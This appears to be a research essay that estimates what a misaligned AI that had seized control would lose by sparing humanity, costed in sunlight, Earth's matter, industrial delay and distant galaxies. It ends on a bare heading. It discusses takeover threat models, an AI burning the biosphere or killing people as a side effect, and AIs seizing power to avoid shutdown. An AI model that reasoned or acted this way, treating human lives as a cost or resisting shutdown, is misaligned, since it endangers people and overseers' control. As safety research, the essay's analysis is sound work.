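An AI could also close the gap and beam light to Earth. In the forum thread *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, the person asking about Earth's fate says that an AI kind enough to leave the planet alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources.

Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would use more energy than letting it through. At the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the AI would have to collect three watts for every watt it delivered, for a total of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Mirrors would waste less because they don't convert the light to electricity and back.

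Beaming has a clear advantage if the AI only wants people to survive. The AI could let the swarm's own infrared keep Earth warm and beam just enough light for crops. Supplying the 8 × 10¹³ watts of crop light worked out above would require collecting about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts of sunlight, about 1/700 of what Earth now receives. But most forests and ocean life would die from lack of light.

| What the AI provides | Share of the Sun's output given up |
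|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Beamed light for crops, with warmth from the swarm's infrared | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Full sunlight through a gap, with outer collectors catching the rest | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Full sunlight, beamed at one-third efficiency | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Full sunlight through a gap, without outer collectors | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

These shares don't include the matter and effort needed for filters, beams and steering. All but the share in the last row are so small that an AI would probably care more about the time spent designing and building the equipment than about the light.

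### Earth's share of the matter

Earth's share of the Solar System's matter is much larger than its share of the Sun's light. The size of its share of matter depends on which material the AI runs short of.

| Compared with | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's whole mass | 3 millionths |
| Elements heavier than helium in the Sun | about 0.02% |
| All eight planets | 0.2% |
| The four rocky planets | half |

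The forum post *On Eating the Sun* argues for the top row. It treats mass as the resource that limits computing, because mass stores energy, and predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. The Sun is 333,000 times as massive as Earth, according to SPS Observer's *Watt how much energy is there* (2025). Such an AI would therefore give up about 3 millionths of the local supply of mass by leaving Earth alone. That fraction is more than 6,000 times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

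An AI that can't yet lift matter out of the Sun would have to get its building material from the planets. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) rules out the four giants as building sites because they contain very little rock or metal, and because sunlight at Jupiter is 27 times weaker than at Earth. The giants do hold many Earth masses of heavier elements, but most of this material lies deep under hydrogen and helium. If the AI can use only the rocky planets, Earth makes up about half of the available mass and Venus most of the rest.

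Giving up half would still leave far more than a swarm needs. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors weigh less than 3% as much as Earth, and the thin-film version weighs about a 6,000th as much. Dyson's sketch was far heavier. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) describes it as all of Jupiter spread into a shell two to three metres thick. At two tonnes per square metre, it would be about 500 times as heavy as the same area of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors. An AI that only wants energy has no reason to build so thickly, because Dyson's shell was thick to give people somewhere to live.

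An AI that wanted as much computing as possible could still use Earth's rock after its swarm had captured the Sun's whole output. More matter would allow a larger and therefore colder swarm, and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit is proportional to its temperature. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that Earth's mass could form a shell at up to 4.5 times Earth's distance from the Sun, with temperatures down to 140 kelvin. Jupiter's mass, if all of it were suitable building material, could form one at up to 81 times Earth's distance, with temperatures down to 33 kelvin. At 140 kelvin, a joule could in principle erase four or five times as many bits as in a swarm at Mercury's distance.

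A misaligned AI would probably use asteroids, moons and Mercury before Earth, because their material is easier to extract. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes over 2 × 10³² joules, which is about a week of the Sun's entire output and more than a hundred times the energy needed to pull Mercury apart.

An AI that left Earth alone for a million years could never recover the sunlight that fell on the planet during that time, but it could still take the planet apart afterwards, having lost only the use of the material in the meantime. If it spared people for as long as the Sun shines, it would have to do without Earth's rock for all of that time, though it could get many times as much matter from other stars.

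## Earth as the only industrial base in the first years

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that has just taken over can't use the rest. Every mine, factory, power station and data centre it controls is on Earth, along with 8 billion people. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. (Ord's figure of 1.2 × 10¹³ watts is lower, but by less than a factor of two.) Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts of food energy, or 4% of that total. So at the start, their share of the energy available to the AI is about 90 million times Earth's share of the Sun's light. Farms also cover about a third of the land.

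That is a serious objection to treating the sunlight figure as all the AI would give up. But people's needs stay roughly constant while the AI's industry grows, so their share of it halves with every doubling. The AI's permanent loss is a delay, whose length depends mostly on how fast its industry doubles.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Today, new factories are of little use without new workers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which AI removes that limit. At first, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching them through phones and advising them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Eventually production shifts to nanotechnology,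 very small machines that can build almost any structure and, like bacteria, copy themselves faster than larger ones can.

They expect robot factories to take about a year to double at first, and they estimate this in two ways. First, American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so they could duplicate their capital in roughly two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. Second, a $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one.

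Growth should then speed up, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from cost records in other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They suggest that the doubling time could eventually fall as low as days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They call their work a rough research note.

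Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar starting speed by a more detailed method in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and adds data on the equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. He assumes that computers and $30,000 robots replace the workers, and calculates how fast the system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

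If factories ran around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year and double in under 11 months. With more expensive mining, a move away from fossil fuels and construction delays, the doubling time would be 1.2 years, or nine months if factories never stopped. Without those other factors, the economy would still double in about a year and a half if robots and computing were ten times as expensive. Binder assumes no new technology apart from the automation, so he considers the result conservative.

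Binder's figure is for an economy already arranged for growth, in which construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with 6% in the United States now. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he estimates that production would take several years to double starting from today's economy. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Posting on a forum as djbinder, he doubts that chip production would hold growth back, though he says he hasn't investigated this in detail.

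Shulman expects much faster growth once technology improves. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that the best solar cells already take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. With roughly another tenfold improvement, he thinks energy supply could double in about a month. He notes that duckweed doubles in a couple of days and some cyanobacteria in 12 hours.

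Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), but objects that Binder shows such growth is possible while saying very little about how likely it is. The objection is weaker after a takeover, since an AI that can take and keep control of the world can presumably run factories. But the AI might take over before it has many robots, and then the first doublings would be slow.

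### What people take from a small economy

Suppose the AI's output would grow at a rate *g* if the AI reinvested all of it, and people use up a fixed amount *C* each year. Output *Y* then grows by *g*(*Y* − *C*) a year instead of *gY*. The surplus, *Y* − *C*, still grows exponentially, but it starts from *Y*₀ − *C* rather than *Y*₀. In the long run the AI is therefore behind by

log₂[1 ÷ (1 − *C*/*Y*₀)] doubling times

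If people take 5% of the initial output, the AI ends up 0.07 doubling times behind where it would otherwise be. That is about four weeks for an economy that doubles every year, and two days for one that doubles every month. If people take half, the AI loses one doubling time. Binder says people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and an AI that maintained this standard of living from the first day would lose 2.3 doubling times, though just keeping people alive would take much less output.

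The formula probably overstates the loss because it treats all output as interchangeable. An AI would need time to turn farms and shops into machine factories, so feeding people from existing farms would slow it less than the farms' share of output suggests.

The AI would also need people at this stage, because it could not run most mines and building sites without human workers until it had enough robots. The tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect comes from directing those workers. An AI that killed everyone this early would lose far more in labor than it saved in food. This need protects only people who can work, and only until robots can replace them.

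The AI might instead take over later, when robots are already common. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. If the economy were 20 times its present size by then, the share that human bodies use would have fallen from 4% to 0.2%. The formula then gives a delay of about one day, even with yearly doubling.

### Plants and animals as fuel

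Soares expects an AI to burn the biosphere for energy. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he writes, from memory, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

His figure is about right. Ecologists estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants. Burning plant matter releases about 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so the whole biosphere holds about 2.2 × 10²² joules. Spread over the land, this is about 150 million joules per square metre. An average square metre of ground receives about 16 million joules of sunlight a day, so the biosphere holds about as much energy as the land receives from the sun in nine days.

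This equals 34 years of humanity's present energy use, and it could power a young machine economy that doubled every year for the first four or five years. But the world's proved coal reserves hold about as much energy. Coal is also drier than living wood, which is about half water, and it lies in thick seams rather than scattered across continents. An AI that already had coal mines would gain little by burning forests too.

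Christiano considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with the time the AI would lose by keeping Earth livable. That seems right unless the AI runs short of other fuel during the first few doublings. A wholly indifferent AI would still burn the forests, as Soares says, but it would have much less reason to burn people. A human body contains about half a billion joules, so burning all of humanity would supply a little over two days of current world energy use.

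### How soon waste heat becomes a problem

80,000 Hours' summary of the Shulman interview names waste heat as the hardest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around. For heat from sources such as nuclear power, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula. If *S* is the sunlight Earth absorbs and *Q* is the extra heat, the average surface temperature rises from 288 kelvin by

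288 × [(1 + *Q*/*S*)^(1/4) − 1] degrees

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Extra heat equal to 1% of this, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, would warm the planet by 0.7 degrees. Humanity's power use of 2 × 10¹³ watts would have to double about six times to produce that much heat.

| Doublings from today | Extra heat in watts | Warming by the formula | What happens around this point |
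|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.7 degrees | Climate change on a familiar scale |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6 degrees | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 degrees | Large areas too hot for people and other mammals |
| 12 | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 42 degrees | Earth starts to lose its water to space |
| 13 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 70 degrees | Waste heat matches all the sunlight reaching Earth |

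Balbi and Lingam take the biological thresholds from other researchers and warn that the formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Climate models that put a runaway greenhouse at 102% to 121% of present sunlight support this warning. That much extra heat would arrive after only seven to ten doublings, so the oceans might be in danger well before the twelfth doubling.

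AI still accounts for a small part of humanity's energy use. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Enlit World in April 2026. This is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the total. For data centres alone to produce 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, their power use would have to double more than 14 times.

Burning fossil fuels would make Earth unlivable sooner than waste heat would. Balbi and Lingam estimate that waste heat now adds 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. An AI burning fossil fuels at 64 times the present rate would double the carbon dioxide in the air in under a year and a half. Christiano thinks this kind of industrial damage to the climate is a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm, and more plausible to most people.

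An AI that wanted to avoid such damage would have to expand industry more slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. Giving up fossil fuels would therefore add three or four years over six doublings. But Binder estimates that a fourfold expansion would use up most of the oil, and if oil and gas became five times as expensive to extract, fossil-fuelled growth would fall to 0.58. The delay would then be only one or two years. All these figures assume today's production methods, and a superintelligence would presumably find better ones.

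Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that panels catch would have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that even perfectly black panels add heat equal to at most 30% of the energy they absorb. The AI would run out of land before heat became the limit. Sunlight on the ground averages about 200 watts per square metre, so panels with 25% efficiency on all the world's land would supply 7.5 × 10¹⁵ watts. That would allow eight or nine doublings but leave no farmland. Panels on a third of the land, roughly the area of the deserts, would still allow seven.

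The oceans also take time to warm. The top 50 metres of the sea and the air above it absorb about 8 × 10²² joules for each degree of warming. If energy use doubled every week, the AI would have released about 1.5 × 10²³ joules by the time its waste heat matched sunlight. That would warm the water and air by about two degrees if the heat spread evenly. With monthly doubling, they would warm by about eight degrees. Places near the factories would get much hotter, and the AI would have to move or stop its industry almost at once. But a fast expansion could finish its Earth-bound stage before most of the planet had warmed, while a slow one would face the full limit on waste heat.

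### What the AI could do at the limit

The AI could cap its industry on Earth and grow in space instead. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes 63 million joules. If the AI used 1% of its 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts for launches and lost 90% of that to inefficiency, it could still launch 600 million tonnes a year. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project starts with a square kilometre of solar panels, which would weigh perhaps 10,000 tonnes. Launch energy would therefore not limit the AI, but it would need enough launchers, and its first machines would take months to reach Mercury.

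The cap matters if industry grows more slowly in space than on Earth. Suppose the AI stops after six doublings when it could have continued to 13. An AI that had continued would have had 2⁷ times as much industry with which to start building in space. To make up for this, the capped AI needs seven more doublings in space, but it also starts there seven Earth doublings earlier. Its delay is

7 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

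If industry doubled equally fast on Earth and in space, the AI would lose almost nothing from the cap. But growth could be faster in either place. Collectors near the Sun get stronger light and never have a night, but as Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation and so need very large radiators. The first factories in space would also depend on Earth for complicated parts such as chips.

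Shading the planet would let the AI keep more of its industry on Earth. To offset 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts of waste heat, it would have to block 1% of the incoming sunlight. A shade 1.5 million kilometres away would need an area of about 1.5 million square kilometres. At four grams per square metre, it would weigh 6 million tonnes and take four days to launch at the rate above.

A larger shade could block just the infrared, which carries about half the energy in sunlight and which plants can't use. This would offset about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, enough for 11 to 12 doublings. The shade would weigh about 2 billion tonnes, and the AI could launch it in four or five months using 10% of its power. The delay would depend on how early the AI started. Rainfall would still change, and the heat would still have to spread out from the factories, so a stable average temperature wouldn't guarantee a stable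 climate everywhere.

If the AI built shelters, it would need to protect only the places where people lived. At 20 tonnes per person, shelters for everyone would take 160 billion tonnes of material, about five years of the world's present concrete production. An economy that had doubled nine times could produce that much in four days. Growing food under lamps would take roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, eight times humanity's present energy use but under 2% of what the AI would have by then. The AI would lose time mainly if it had to wait for people to get inside, and building the shelters near their homes would shorten the wait.

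Waste heat would eventually push any fast-growing AI into space, even one that didn't slow down to keep Earth's surface livable. Four doublings after waste heat matched sunlight, the planet would have to radiate at about 280 °C to shed that heat, which would ruin most machines too. An AI that spared people would have to leave several doublings earlier.

### Estimates of the delay

Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year", though he thinks the estimate is complicated because it depends on how the expansion unfolds. He would expect a delay of hours or days under the faster takeoff views he associates with MIRI, which he finds implausible. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He doesn't say how much longer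 the delay would be if the AI preserved Earth.

Neither of them shows a calculation, but the formula for capped industry gives a rough check on their guesses. In the table below, the first doubling takes a year, the AI caps its industry on Earth after six doublings, and industry in space takes twice as long to double as it would on Earth. Growth never speeds up in the top row. In the other rows it speeds up at different rates, all within the range that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely. No doubling on Earth takes less than three days.

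| The growth rate doubles | Time until the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 years | 7 years |
| Every five doublings | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Every three doublings | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| Every doubling | 2 years | 24 days |

Greenblatt's upper figure of a year fits a growth rate that doubles with every three doublings of the economy, which is roughly how the whole economy has behaved. A delay of under a month requires much faster improvement, or space industry that is nearly as fast as industry on Earth. The delay also depends on the AI economy's starting size. If it began at the size of today's data centres, it would need 14 doublings to reach the heat limit and would have improved more by then. If its growth rate doubled every three doublings, it would be doubling every two weeks when it reached the limit, and the delay would fall from a year to about eight weeks.

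An AI could shorten these delays by starting in space before it reached the cap, by shading Earth, or by exceeding the cap for a few weeks while the oceans were still cool. A delay of months or less therefore seems plausible if the AI's technology improves quickly, but an AI limited to today's production methods could lose years.

A delay of only hours or days is harder to believe if people are to stay physically alive. The AI can double its factories faster as its technology improves, but people would still need time to reach shelters, and many would die if the AI moved everyone by force in an afternoon. If the whole expansion took only days, waiting for people to reach shelter might be the AI's main reason to slow it, unless it had prepared the shelters before the takeover.

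These figures all rest on very little modelling. Binder, Davidson and Hadshar study how fast machines could multiply, but not how much slower they would multiply if people had to survive alongside them. Balbi and Lingam calculate heating for civilisations whose energy use grows by 1% to 3% a year, not for one whose energy use doubles every month. Nobody seems to have combined a growth model with a climate model and a plan for moving industry into space, so the table leaves out factors that could change its results severalfold, such as how long it would take to build the first self-sufficient factory in space.

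## What a delay costs

If sparing humanity delays an AI's expansion by a month or a year, the AI loses the resources that move out of reach or burn up in that time. A patient AI that wants galaxies loses a tiny fraction of them, but an AI that cares more about the near future can lose millions of times as much, by its own values, from the same delay.

### How galaxies go out of reach

Space expands between groups of galaxies but not within them, because gravity holds each group together. Ord measures distances on today's scale, as if on a map drawn now. A ray of light that leaves Earth today covers one light year of that map in its first year. Once space has stretched to twice its present size, each light year on the map spans two light years of actual space, so the ray covers only half a light year of the map per year. In the standard model of cosmology, the stretching never stops, and in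 the long run it doubles distances every 12 billion years. The ray therefore covers less of the map each year, and even in unlimited time it travels only 16.5 billion light years on the map.

A ray that leaves a year later misses the first year's progress and gets one light year less far. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius *R*, so the share of the reachable universe lost in a year is

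3 ÷ *R* = 3 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. An AI with slower ships can reach fewer galaxies but loses about the same share of them with each year of delay, as long as its ships travel at 2% of the speed of light or more. A delay of a million years puts about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would remain within reach.

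This formula counts the galaxies an AI reaches, regardless of when it arrives. If the AI gets its energy from starlight, arrival time matters too, because stars burn out whether or not their light is collected. For such cases Ord has suggested 4 ÷ *R*, or about one part in 4 billion a year. A later start reduces the volume the AI can reach, which accounts for three powers of *R*, and the collecting time at every star, which accounts for the fourth. The correction is small, and it might not matter to an AI that could exploit black holes. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass that way, so such an AI would lose little by missing the starlight.

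Christiano reached a similar estimate in 2013 with a much shorter argument, which the EA Forum summarises in its wiki entry on astronomical waste. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so one shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. The observed expansion of the universe and the burning of stars seem consistent with this. His figure is half of Ord's, which is close for an argument that uses little more than the age of the universe.

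Recent observations cast some doubt on the standard model, which assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the model. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars that suggests dark energy changes over time. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. However, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) describes astronomers' relief at evidence that the acceleration continues.

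If the acceleration ended for good, Ord's limit on the number of reachable galaxies would disappear, and the AI would lose a smaller share by waiting. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear everything apart, and the AI would have less time. In either case, the AI would lose little by waiting a month unless the change came extremely soon. By the 3 ÷ *R* formula, a month's delay would lose a millionth of the total only if the AI's reach were about 250,000 light years instead of 16.5 billion.

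### One galaxy a year, or four

Popular accounts often say that one galaxy slips out of reach every year. Ord's rounded figures imply four, since he has 20 billion galaxies shrinking by one part in 5 billion. (His own text says three, because he calculated with 17.5 billion galaxies before rounding up.)

The lower number comes from a lower count of galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts about 4 billion galaxies in the reachable universe, and one part in 5 billion of that per year is slightly less than one galaxy a year. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted about 4 billion for probes launched at 99% of the speed of light. Their probes reach about 13 billion light years away, which covers roughly half of Ord's volume, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume about half as many galaxies per unit of volume as Ord does.

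People make mistakes when they take the fraction lost from one source and the number of galaxies from another. A commenter under *On Eating the Sun* correctly puts the loss from a two-year delay at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the universe, then converts it into 200 galaxies. That would require 500 billion reachable galaxies, which is closer to Ord's estimate for the whole observable universe. Using his estimate for the reachable part, a two-year delay would lose six to eight galaxies.

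The number of galaxies lost each year is a poor measure of the loss from a delay. Ord notes that astronomers may yet find many more small, faint galaxies, which would raise the number without making the loss any worse.

### A month's delay in stars

With a one-month delay, the AI loses a twelfth of what it would lose in a year, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe (one part in 60 billion). Even if the reachable universe has only 10²¹ stars, the bottom of Ord's range, that is about 17 billion stars.

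| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 500 million to 50 billion |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 17 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 200 billion to 20 trillion |
| 7 years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 trillion to 140 trillion |

Whether an AI would care about the tiny share or the enormous number depends on its goals.

The same conversion turns the shares that Christiano and Greenblatt quote into delays. A billionth of the reachable universe corresponds to five years, and a trillionth to less than two days. Greenblatt's "less than one billionth" for preserving Earth therefore allows a fairly long delay. His trillionth for uploads would require the AI to scan everyone with almost no interruption to its work.

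Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is only 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ of the output of 10²¹ stars like it. An AI would lose about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as much from a month's delay as from giving up Earth's sunlight. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, and with Ord's estimate of their combined power, the ratio falls to about 3 × 10¹⁸. An AI that gave up Earth's sunlight for good would lose no more than if it had set out a trillionth of a second late, and could give humans the entire Sun for the equivalent of a delay of a millisecond or two.

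For an AI that can spread through the universe, the sunlight is by far the smaller of the two costs, although people quote it much more often. The billionaire in Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big* (2024) has $170 billion, of which the sunlight would cost him $77 and a month's delay just under $3. The delay has the lower figure only because it is a share of a fortune that includes all the other stars, while the $77 is a share of the Sun's output alone. The AI also loses this time at the start, but doesn't have to give up any sunlight until it has built a swarm.

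A patient AI should worry more about losing everything than about a delay. Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling space wastes the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives in our supercluster alone. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. For a misaligned AI that wanted galaxies, even a one-in-60-billion chance that the surviving humans would defeat it would be as bad as a month's delay.

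The AI could also make up for a month's delay by building faster ships. A ship travelling near the speed of light would need to go only 1.5 millimetres per second faster. This helps only if the AI uses the month for research it would otherwise have skipped. But if it was already going to spend years improving its ships before launch, a month's pause in factory building might not move the launch date.

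Some AIs that were willing to wait would lose even less from a delay. Computers can use less energy when they are colder, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that an AI that waited 500 billion years could in principle do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy, though other researchers have questioned this strategy. If the AI wanted to run one vast computation and collect all the results in one place, distant galaxies would add little, because they would have to send their results while the universe was still relatively warm. The AI would rely mainly on a single cluster of galaxies, which gravity would hold together during the delay.

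### What impatience does to the figure

All of this assumes that the AI values a galaxy equally whenever it gets it. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at a rate *r*, so that something it gets after *t* years counts for only *e*^(−*rt*) as much as the same thing today. If everything it wants arrives late by *t* years, it loses this share of its total value:

1 − *e*^(−*rt*), or roughly *rt* when the delay is short

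At a discount rate of 1% a year, a month's delay loses the AI 0.01 ÷ 12, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, of the value it could otherwise get. That is some 50 million times the loss from cosmic expansion. The AI cares about what it can build in the next few centuries, and all of that arrives a month late. Anything it gets in a million years is worth practically nothing to it, so losing distant galaxies hardly adds to the loss.

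| Discount rate per year | Time for value to halve | Loss from a month's delay | Value left after a five-year takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | practically all |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.5% |
| 1% | 69 years | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 95% |
| 10% | 7 years | 8 × 10⁻³ | 61% |
| 100% | 8 months | 8 × 10⁻² | 0.7% |

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives impatience as one reason a very small motive might not save people. His example is an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. As the table shows, a discount rate of 0.0012% a year is enough for a month's delay to lose it a millionth. That is very little impatience, since an AI with that rate would still care half as much about the year 60,000 as about today.

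An AI could also behave this way without any preference for getting things early. If it faces a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it should weigh the future much as if it discounted at 1%. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make this point about people, arguing that the risk of human extinction is an indispensable part of the discount rate. They find that people can at least partly hedge against individual death by having children. An AI could similarly hedge by copying itself, which leaves only dangers that would destroy all the copies at once. The most obvious ones, such as human resistance or a rival AI, should shrink after a secure takeover. But if the AI stays vulnerable until it has spread into space, delaying that spread by a month exposes it to these dangers for another month.

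Experiments on present systems are weak evidence of how patient a superintelligence would be. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models, given a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and more money later, discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. Their discounting was still steep: on the questionnaire's usual scale, a month's wait would reduce a payment's value to the models by roughly 5% to 12%, compared with 28% for people.

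But the preference wasn't stable. Reasoning step by step made one model less patient and a larger one more patient. The main model in the study also failed a simple planning test. Given a deadline that only a six-month investment could meet, it picked a ten-year one about half the time. The best commercial models almost always chose correctly, so the failure may not last. But these results don't show what those models would want for themselves.

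The shape of the discounting also matters. Psychologists usually describe human impatience with a hyperbolic curve, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, so an extra month reduces the value of resources a billion years away by only about one part in 12 billion. An AI with this kind of impatience might rush to get something this week and still lose very little, by its own reckoning, if its plans for other galaxies slipped by a month.

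### Whether impatient AIs would take over at all

Greenblatt responds to his own exception by arguing that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from taking over, especially if much of the value has faded by the time the takeover is complete, and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

This works for very impatient AIs, because at a discount rate of 100% a year, less than 1% of the value is left after a five-year takeover. But at 1% a year, 95% is left, and a month's delay still loses 50 million times as much value as it would for a patient AI. So an AI with a discount rate between roughly 0.001% and a few per cent a year can be impatient enough for the delay to matter and still want control nearly as much as a patient AI does.

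A simple model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, points the same way. An AI earns a fixed reward at each step, and humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step unless it takes control. Takeover always works but has a one-off cost. If the AI multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each step it has to wait, the largest cost it would accept, measured in steps' worth of reward, is

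γ ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, this comes to 99 − 50.25, or about 49 steps. If a step is a year, this is the AI that discounts at about 1% a year, and it would give up almost half of what it expects from secure control to get that control. With γ = 0.5, the AI wouldn't take over even if it had to give up nothing, although it faces a 50% risk of shutdown at every step.

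The model probably makes impatient AIs look safer than they are. It assumes the AI's reward is the same after takeover as before, so the AI gains only protection from shutdown. If control also raised the reward by more than a third, even the AI with γ = 0.5 would gain from a costless takeover. A real takeover might multiply the AI's resources many times within a few years.

Deals also appeal less to mildly impatient AIs than Greenblatt's reply suggests. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a misaligned AI that never gets a good enough chance to take over, and a more capable successor that does. A deal with the first AI could have revealed its misalignment and produced useful safety work. But that AI was unlikely to gain power, so it might have accepted a deal even if it were patient. An AI that discounts at 1% a year and has a 50% chance of winning control within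 five years values that chance at nearly half of everything it could win. Humans would have to offer something comparable. They could tempt a far more impatient AI with much less, but they would have to deliver it immediately, because that AI would also discount promises about the future.

Greenblatt's reply therefore implies that the most impatient AIs are unlikely to take over, but it doesn't exclude mildly impatient ones. An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would accept a month's delay only if its motive to spare humanity were worth about one part in 1,200 of everything it values, which is close to what Greenblatt calls a large motive.

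### AIs that want only local or near-term things

The usual sunlight fraction is the right figure for an AI that never intends to leave the Solar System. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so if the AI starts collecting its light a month late, it loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, which happens to match the figure for the reachable universe. If it leaves Earth its sunlight for all that time, it gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 27 times as much. The delay becomes the larger loss only if it lasts more than about two years and three months.

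An AI with a deadline can lose a lot from even a short delay. Suppose an AI wants to have as many machines as possible ten years from now and doesn't care what happens afterwards. If its industry is still doubling every year when the deadline comes, starting a month late leaves it with 6% fewer machines. If industry is doubling every month by then, the same delay leaves it with half as many. Greenblatt's reply is not very reassuring here, because this AI has a great deal to gain from taking over early. The reply helps only if the deadline comes before the AI could benefit from a takeover.

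Other AIs might want something small and nearby, such as never being switched off. They would have no use for a fast industrial expansion, so they would lose nothing by slowing one down. They might still seize power to protect what they have. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers could keep such AIs content for a while by giving them what they want, but that the risk of a takeover would still be high once the AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity. Greenblatt adds that even AIs with no interest in fast expansion might kill people as a side effect of what they were doing.

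## Why a low price is not a reason to pay

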